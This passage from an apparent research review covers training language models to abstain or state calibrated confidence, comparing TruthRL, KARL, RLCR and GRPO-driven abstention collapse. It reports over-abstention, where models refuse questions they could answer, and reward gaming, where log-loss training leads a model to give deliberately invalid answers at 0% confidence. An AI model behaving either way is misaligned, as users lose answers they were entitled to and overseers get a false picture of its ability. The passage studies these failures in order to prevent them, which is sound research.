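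Qwen's accuracy fell the most. Without retrieval, it dropped from 30.6% to 24.9% on CRAG and from 7.9% to 3.6% on MuSiQue. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones (25.0% and 23.5%), so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining every time. A model that followed a 50% threshold would be right on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, so the caution Qwen learned on CRAG transferred imperfectly.

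R-Tuning transferred much worse to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues found that it cut accuracy from 83.0% to 2.4% because the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems. TruthRL raised accuracy to 84.6% and lowered errors from 16.3% to 12.7%. A model trained on fixed labels can apparently say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

TruthRL also helped larger models, though by less. On CRAG with retrieval, errors fell from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

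### Which parts of the reward matter?

Wei and colleagues retrained Llama with different rewards for abstaining. They concluded that 0 was best, but their truthfulness score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which is the cost that 0 suits. The last column of this table recalculates the scores with a penalty of 3:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
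|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

With the larger penalty, the best of the three rewards is 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, as the formula predicts. The right reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much harm an error does in use.

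Another version used the 256-sample probe during reinforcement learning, giving the model +1 for abstaining on questions outside the knowledge boundary. With a binary reward for the other questions, this lowered the average error rate from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding it to the ternary reward left errors almost unchanged and lowered the truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this to measuring the boundary only once, while training keeps changing it.

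Learning from fresh samples also made a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, here with "I don't know" as the better response to questions outside the boundary. It lowered the average error rate from the untrained model's 54.1% to 51.1%. Rebuilding the pairs after each round lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL's error rate was 18.8%.

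The choice of grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule, Llama ended up abstaining on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering seem riskier than it is.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, retrained the same two base models on NaturalQuestions with TruthRL's ternary reward. Errors again fell sharply, but accuracy fell more than in the original experiments. On NaturalQuestions, Llama's error rate dropped from 55.3% to 11.5% and its accuracy from 38.7% to 34.9%. On biomedical questions, which were not part of the training, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. Qwen's accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83% of the questions. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions was even lower with R-Tuning, at 24.8%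 for Llama and 9.3% for Qwen. *KARL* attributes the accuracy losses under TruthRL's reward to a rapid rise in abstention early in training.

One possible remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining during training. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases the adjustment on the outcomes of each group of sampled responses. This method beat the fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

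### Varying the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rewards on two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. They trained with GRPO on about 8,000 examples, sampling eight responses to each question.

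| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | untrained | – | 44.8% | 6.6% | 48.6% |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 50.8% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 46.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | untrained | – | 65.4% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 0% | 39.3% |
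| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |

The first setting fits the theory. A random pick from four options is right 25% of the time, so a model with a 25% threshold never gains by abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between abstention rewards of −0.25 and 0. Before training, it answered about half of the questions correctly, which is close to the 50% threshold, so a small change in the reward could move many questions across it. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which is more than a 65% threshold should require, unless it could never be that sure of an answer.

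Jha and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. Compared with the untrained Qwen given the same "I don't know" option, training with a reward of −0.25 increased errors. A reward of 0 left errors unchanged and lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points. Only a reward of 0.3 clearly reduced errors, removing 17.0 points of wrong answers and 17.4 points of right ones. This change lowers the score slightly, from 38.1 to 37.7, if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but raises it from −16.5 to +17.1 if the penalty is 3 points.

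The test set also had only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The overall trend is clearer than the differences between neighbouring settings.

On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning (GRPO) alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model wrote "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Errors still fell from 54.0% to 34.0%, because the model got better at mathematics.

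To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite to abstain, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5. In one version they assigned "I don't know" to a random 30% of training questions, and in another to the questions that the base model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. The random labels worked better, with 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong for the R-Tuning labels. Jha and colleagues think the R-Tuning labels did worse because the model abstained about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. If so, the first stage mainly needs to get the model to say "I don't know" some of the time, and the reward can then teach it when to do so.

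### Following a threshold stated in the question

All these methods build one threshold into a model. Confidence targets require a model to change its threshold when the instructions change, and ordinary models do this poorly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models abstained about as often whatever the penalty, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then had a program decide whether to answer by comparing each model's stated confidence with the answer threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored higher this way, but still below zero, the score for always abstaining. The models were failing to act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high.

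Training on stated targets didn't help at first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Kalai and colleagues' instruction with a random target for each training question, and penalized wrong answers to match. The model abstained and erred at about the same rates whatever the target was.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited effect of the penalty's size to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 99. The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

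He and his colleagues therefore dropped the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This scaling doesn't move the threshold, because it multiplies all three rewards by the same positive number. Scaling the rewards down fully from the start left the model unable to tell targets apart, while never scaling them down made its abstention rate swing sharply during training.

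With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model learned to abstain more often as the target rose. Between targets of 10% and 90%, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks went from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The behavior of a model trained with TruthRL hardly changed with the target. When the target was 0, so that the model had to answer, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained with a binary reward.

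The answers still fell short of a 90% accuracy target, most of all on factual recall. He and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model met its targets almost perfectly in mathematics. But on SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA, its answers fell short of the target accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as with a binary reward. The model did abstain more often, which raised its average score from −0.31 to −0.13, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0.

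## When does penalising errors make a model stop answering?

A rational agent that loses 4.5 points for each wrong answer would answer only when it was at least about 82% sure of being right. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's probability of answering in many small steps, without calculating a threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions those steps lead the model to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

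### Three conditions for a collapse

The collapse needs three conditions together. Removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse.

The first is that answering every question loses points on average. Suppose 80% of the questions in a model's training set are hard and the rest are easy, and the model gets 25% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, answering a hard question scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 4.5 = −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = +0.725. Answering everything therefore averages −2.36 points per question.

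The model must also base its decision to answer on a limited internal signal that all questions share. The quickest way to stop the losses on hard questions is then to lower its general tendency to answer, which makes it stop answering easy questions too. The signal can vary only within a fixed range, so it takes a long time to outweigh a large drop in that tendency. If each question had its own setting, the model would end up close to the correct threshold.

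Finally, abstention has to be a discrete action that the model takes during training instead of answering. Every abstention scores 0, so the score doesn't show whether an answer would have been right.

### Why the original model doesn't pull it back

Practitioners expect the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model to prevent extreme changes, but its pull fades together with the reward signal. For a single question, the two forces on the model's tendency to answer are:

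push from the reward = a(1 − a) × [q − (1 − q)L]

pull towards the original model = a(1 − a) × β × d

Here a is the probability of answering, q is the chance that the answer is right, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and d is the distance from the original model in log-odds, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)). Both forces contain a(1 − a) because a change in the log-odds hardly changes the probability of answering when a is close to 0.

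If a model originally answered 88% of the time and its probability of answering has fallen to 50%, d is about 2 and the pull back is about 0.5β. If the probability has fallen to 0.01%, d is about 11, but a(1 − a) is only 0.0001, so the pull is about 0.001β. The pull is over 400 times weaker in the second case, even though the model has moved more than five times as far.

The total penalty for drifting is also small. For this model, abstaining on every question adds a penalty of 2.1β, or 0.002 points at the common setting of β = 0.001, but raises the score by about two points per question in the example above. Measuring drift in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as answers became rarer, but standard training doesn't do this.

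### Why the collapse looks like progress

In the example, answering everything averages −2.36 points, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions averages +0.145. A model that stops answering altogether therefore gets 94% of the possible improvement. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it climb steeply and level off just below zero, much as it might in a successful run.

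Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to training time, so training ten times as long leaves about a tenth of the loss. A developer can see the problem only by also tracking how many questions the model answers.

### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

GRPO can also change the threshold that the model learns. Suppose that a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions:

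| The one answer | Its reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.976 | −2.65 |

The advantage of a wrong answer is (−L + L/8) ÷ (√7 × L/8). L cancels, so the advantage is −√7 whatever the penalty. A right answer gets +√7, so an answer with probability q of being right has an average advantage of √7 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 50%. A penalty of 4.5 therefore acts as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. Training then encourages answers that are 60% or 70% likely to be right, which the penalty was designed to discourage.

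The size of the penalty stops affecting the updates only when answers are rare, at less than about one per group. When answers are more common, the penalty still determines whether training favours answering. On questions between the two thresholds, the effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model answers them. Che and colleagues trained a small decision rule on top of a frozen language model and confirmed that the size of the penalty made no difference to the updates where answers were rare.

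Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues did for confidence targets, restores the size of the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions three times, with different random seeds. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The penalty for an error was 4.5. Each response had to start with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing. Training didn't divide by the standard deviation.

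On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, and to 0.002% or lower by step 8,000. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

A control removed only the reward signal from the hard questions. The median then stayed at 100% in all three pairs of runs, so the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the pull towards the original model was almost zero.

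A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was more cautious to begin with. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. Its probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 100%, though the average reached only 65%. Such a recovery is possible under the theory but can take extremely long. The 7B result comes from a single seed, so it doesn't show how often or when larger models recover.

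Che and colleagues tested one model family and built the training sets so that a model would lose points by answering every question. They didn't test free-form refusals, and the version of the theorem that covers whole responses doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar collapse when the model reasoned before deciding. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let it end its reasoning with either a number or "I don't know". Before this training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering broke even at a penalty of about 2.3 (0.70 ÷ 0.30) for a wrong answer.

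| Penalty | Answer threshold | Held-out problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two seeds) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two seeds) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The run with a penalty of 2.9 should also have been at risk, because the model started below the 75% accuracy threshold. But its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps, before it had stopped answering. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% threshold. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model's accuracy passes the threshold before it stops answering.

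### Why ternary rewards often work

TruthRL reduced false answers without making the model stop answering, as did Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. TruthRL and TIAR both use a penalty of 1, so GRPO's erasure doesn't affect the threshold. Answering may also have earned more reward than abstaining on their training data. Before training, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG when it had retrieved pages, which fits this explanation.

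In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a penalty of 1 also made a model selective. On one logic puzzle, a model trained without a penalty answered wrongly 93.8% of the time, even though its reasoning repeatedly included statements that it was struggling. The model trained with the penalty was wrong 9.4% of the time and right 42.2% of the time.

However, even a penalty of 1 can be too high for some models. All but three models scored below zero in the first round of AA-Omniscience, which uses this penalty. Che and colleagues calculate that training those models on such questions with the same penalty would initially push them towards abstaining, if they abstain whenever their confidence is below a sharp cutoff.

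Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The model began with more wrong answers than right ones, and with batches of 64 questions per update, it soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Yet the TruthRL-style model in their main comparison still answered 46% of the test questions, so collapse is possible but not certain when answering loses points on average.

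### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues call this failure the "abstention trap" and trace it to the mix of responses early in training. Most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always gets a positive advantage, and there is no right answer to reinforce.

Their method, KARL, chooses the rewards for each group by checking whether any of its eight responses is right:

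| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answers | – | +1 | −1 |

For example, a group of eight responses might have one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under TruthRL's reward, the average is −0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of +0.71. Under KARL's reward, the average is −0.75 and each abstention has an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages abstaining. The check uses fresh responses, so it also tracks changes in what the model can answer.

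Training with this reward alone still made the model abstain too often, since most groups have no right answer at first. KARL therefore trains in two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which a group without a right answer produces no update. The other half use KARL's reward, to keep some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

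This table adds KARL's results to those for the ternary reward on NaturalQuestions (NQ) and on the biomedical questions, called BioASQ. The last two columns calculate the score for each result with penalties of 1 and 3:

| Model and test | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
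| | ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | none | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 11.9 | −75.9 |
| | ternary reward | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| | KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | none | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| | ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
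| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 | −46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BioASQ | none | 43.2% | 21.8% | 35.0% | 8.2 | −61.8 |
| | ternary reward | 25.2% | 67.8% | 7.0% | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| | KARL | 43.0% | 35.2% | 21.8% | 21.2 | −22.4 |

KARL kept or improved the untrained models' accuracy while substantially cutting their errors. Compared with the ternary reward, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Right answers rose far more than wrong ones for Llama on BioASQ (18.7 points against 5.5), but less than wrong ones for Qwen on NaturalQuestions (14.4 against 19.1). KARL scores higher in three of the four comparisons when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but the ternary reward scores higher in three when it is 3.

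The reason is that KARL, like the 256-sample test of the knowledge boundary, counts a question as answerable if even one attempt is right. If a model is right 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of including a right answer. When it does, KARL penalizes abstaining, even though any one answer is four times as likely to be wrong as right. This suits uses in which mistakes do little harm.

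The method is also sensitive to the first-stage reward and the choice of training questions. Using only the binary reward in the first stage eliminated abstentions, and the second stage didn't restore them. When trained on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong, because few of the training questions were beyond its knowledge.

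Bottman and Oblomkov's results support the general idea of improving a model's answers before encouraging caution. In one of their logic tasks, a model could attempt a checkable answer or make an unproven claim for a smaller, guaranteed reward. A model trained on those rewards from the start soon attempted a checkable answer on only 4% to 15% of the problems that called for one. When training began with a phase that rewarded only valid proofs, that rate never fell below 67%. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this two-phase training on abstention.

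### Applying the threshold after training

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence score, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how accurate the score is. After training, a program withholds any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold.

The training signal for confidence doesn't fade in the same way. With a Brier score, the push on a reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is right. This doesn't depend on the probability of answering. If an answer is 60% likely to be right and the model reports 1%, the push is 1.18 towards higher confidence. The developer can also choose a different confidence threshold for answering in each use without retraining.

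On the same mixture of questions that caused the collapse, the 1.5B model's coverage (the share of reliably answerable questions with confidence above the 82% threshold) rose from 47% to around 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, again with one seed, reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activations, and Che and colleagues haven't shown that the remedy works for confidence the model writes in its response.

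### Measuring over-abstention

Over-abstention means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. A high abstention rate alone doesn't prove over-abstention, because the model may have been right to abstain. Che and colleagues' forced answers and Bottman and Oblomkov's records of which problems the model had solved before training give direct evidence. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) counts refusals on questions whose answers a model knew beforehand. One Qwen model trained to abstain refused 38% of a set of general questions, but only 8% of questions about capitals of former states that it had known.

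Benchmarks usually count a question as answerable if it has a known answer, even if the model doesn't know it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a HalluLens benchmark result in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted on one task but refused 57% of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because the model may not have known the answers.

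AbstentionBench, which Pan and colleagues used, measures both kinds of mistake with recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If half of a test's questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%. F1 is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on the answerable questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to measure abstaining too much and too little in AI agents.

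Gao and colleagues' combined score, Rely, is (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T, where T is the share of right answers, U the share of abstentions and F the share of wrong answers. A model that always abstains scores 0, but a cautious model can also score lower than one that makes many more errors. Qwen trained with a binary reward was wrong on 63% of NaturalQuestions and scored 37, while Qwen trained with the ternary reward was wrong on 5.1% and scored 26.

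Released models also abstain often on some tests. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-mini declined to answer 50% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%, and it treats these rates as signs of over-abstention. But the rates don't show how many of the declined questions the models would have answered correctly. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA runs, for instance, most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions prevented errors.

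## Can a model be trained to report how likely it is to be right?

Che and colleagues' alternative to training abstention depends on accurate confidence scores. To give such scores, a model needs some internal information about how reliable its answer is, and it has to be trained so that the number it states reflects that information.

### Signals of knowledge inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. One group of features, active by default, leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the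 model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't have this effect, so the model declines to answer.

The researchers then changed these features directly to test whether they cause the behaviour. When they activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the features for unknown names, Claude replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The model can make the same error without any interference if it recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. Recognizing the name suppresses the default reply, and the model makes up an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Familiarity with a name is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model can answer. Anthropic also warns that its method captures a small part of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

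*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations, such as the question's wording and topic.

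To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, researchers took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two groups. Because all 50 answers were correct, this difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it to the activations while the model processed new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often.

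Stated confidence also helped predict abstention, although it was worse than word probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's activations just before the answer contained more information than either measure. An ordinary model's stated confidence therefore leaves out some of the information in its activations, and training might recover part of it.

### RLCR: rewarding the answer and the number

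Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It takes the binary reward for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence:

reward = z − (q − z)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
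| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

A wrong answer costs almost nothing if the model gives it 10% confidence. This might seem to encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated and useless. The expected reward shows why that doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model expects p points for correctness and loses the expected Brier penalty, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This leaves:

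expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states the true probability. An answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. A calibrated model scores p² on average, which rises with p, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer scores 0, the lowest average a calibrated model can get.

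However, RLCR gives a model less incentive than ordinary training with a binary reward to improve answers that are unlikely to be right. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under a binary reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

Not every proper scoring rule keeps the incentive to be right. Log loss, another common one, gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With a 1-point bonus for being right, a calibrated model's expected reward is:

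p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. An honest attempt therefore has to be about 65% likely to be right before its expected score is higher than that of a deliberate error.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. A right answer can get a larger penalty than a wrong one given with the same confidence q, and the bonus for being right must at least cover the difference at every q. With the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a 1-point bonus is enough. With log loss, it is ln((1 − q) ÷ q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

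A small prediction game demonstrated the problem. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with log loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was zero. After training with the Brier score instead, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

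The game was designed to keep the model uncertain, and the same collapse didn't happen on real questions. On HotpotQA, training with log loss gave 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than training with the Brier score. Dropping the bonus for being right did cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where a model trained only on the Brier score soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

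### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering each question required two particular paragraphs. The researchers kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so that the model would encounter different degrees of uncertainty. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

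The comparison model went through the same kind of training with a binary reward. Because it had never learned to state a confidence, the researchers added a sentence after each answer that prompted it for a number. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether that model's answers were right. The other datasets in this table are six sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions:

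| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier did, without requiring a second large model.

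Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.21. The model's confidence scores could also be inconsistent with each other. When it gave incompatible answers to the same question in different attempts, its confidence in them should have added up to at most 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

Averages over datasets can also hide differences. On the CommonsenseQA dataset, the model trained with a binary reward looked well calibrated because it gave 85% to 100% confidence to nearly every answer and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

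The results were similar for two other models. Training OLMo-2-7B with RLCR instead of a binary reward lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.48 to 0.20 on the other datasets. With Qwen3-8B, the improvement on HotpotQA was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Which parts of RLCR matter?

Damani and colleagues tested how much the written analysis of uncertainty contributes by telling the trained model to skip it. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets, while responses on HotpotQA became less than half as long. Asking the model trained with a binary reward to write an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from including the confidence number in the reward.

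GRPO's dependence on sampled responses limits RLCR too. Wang and colleagues point out that RLCR learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If every response in a group is wrong and states 90% confidence, every reward is −0.81, so all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn from that group to state a lower confidence.

Rewarding a model for abstaining was a poor substitute for scoring its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told it to answer every question and state its confidence, it was as accurate as the RLCR model, but its ECE was 0.31. To maximize the abstention reward, a model only has to learn whether an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which doesn't require distinguishing 60% from 90%.

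RLCR also worked on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, the model had an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the binary reward, and an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26. But its written analyses were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps in a solution. The researchers tried to improve them by fine-tuning the base model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR.

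The warm-up lowered ECE further, from 0.10 to 0.08 on mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 on five unfamiliar datasets. But accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit the model picked up while training on mathematics, not from lost knowledge.

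Stated confidence can also help a model choose between its own answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence. The winning answer was right more often than the winner of a simple majority vote.

### Does a binary reward damage calibration?

Damani and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. On HotpotQA, training with the binary reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE rose only on the unfamiliar datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. For OLMo-2 and Qwen3, ECE on those datasets changed by 0.01 or less.

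Both changes have the same explanation. After training with a binary reward, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others, and these error rates match its ECE on each. A model's ECE equals its error rate if it states 100% confidence every time, and nearly all of this model's confidence scores were above 90%. Training raised its accuracy on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence. On the other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed while its confidence rose, so the gap widened.

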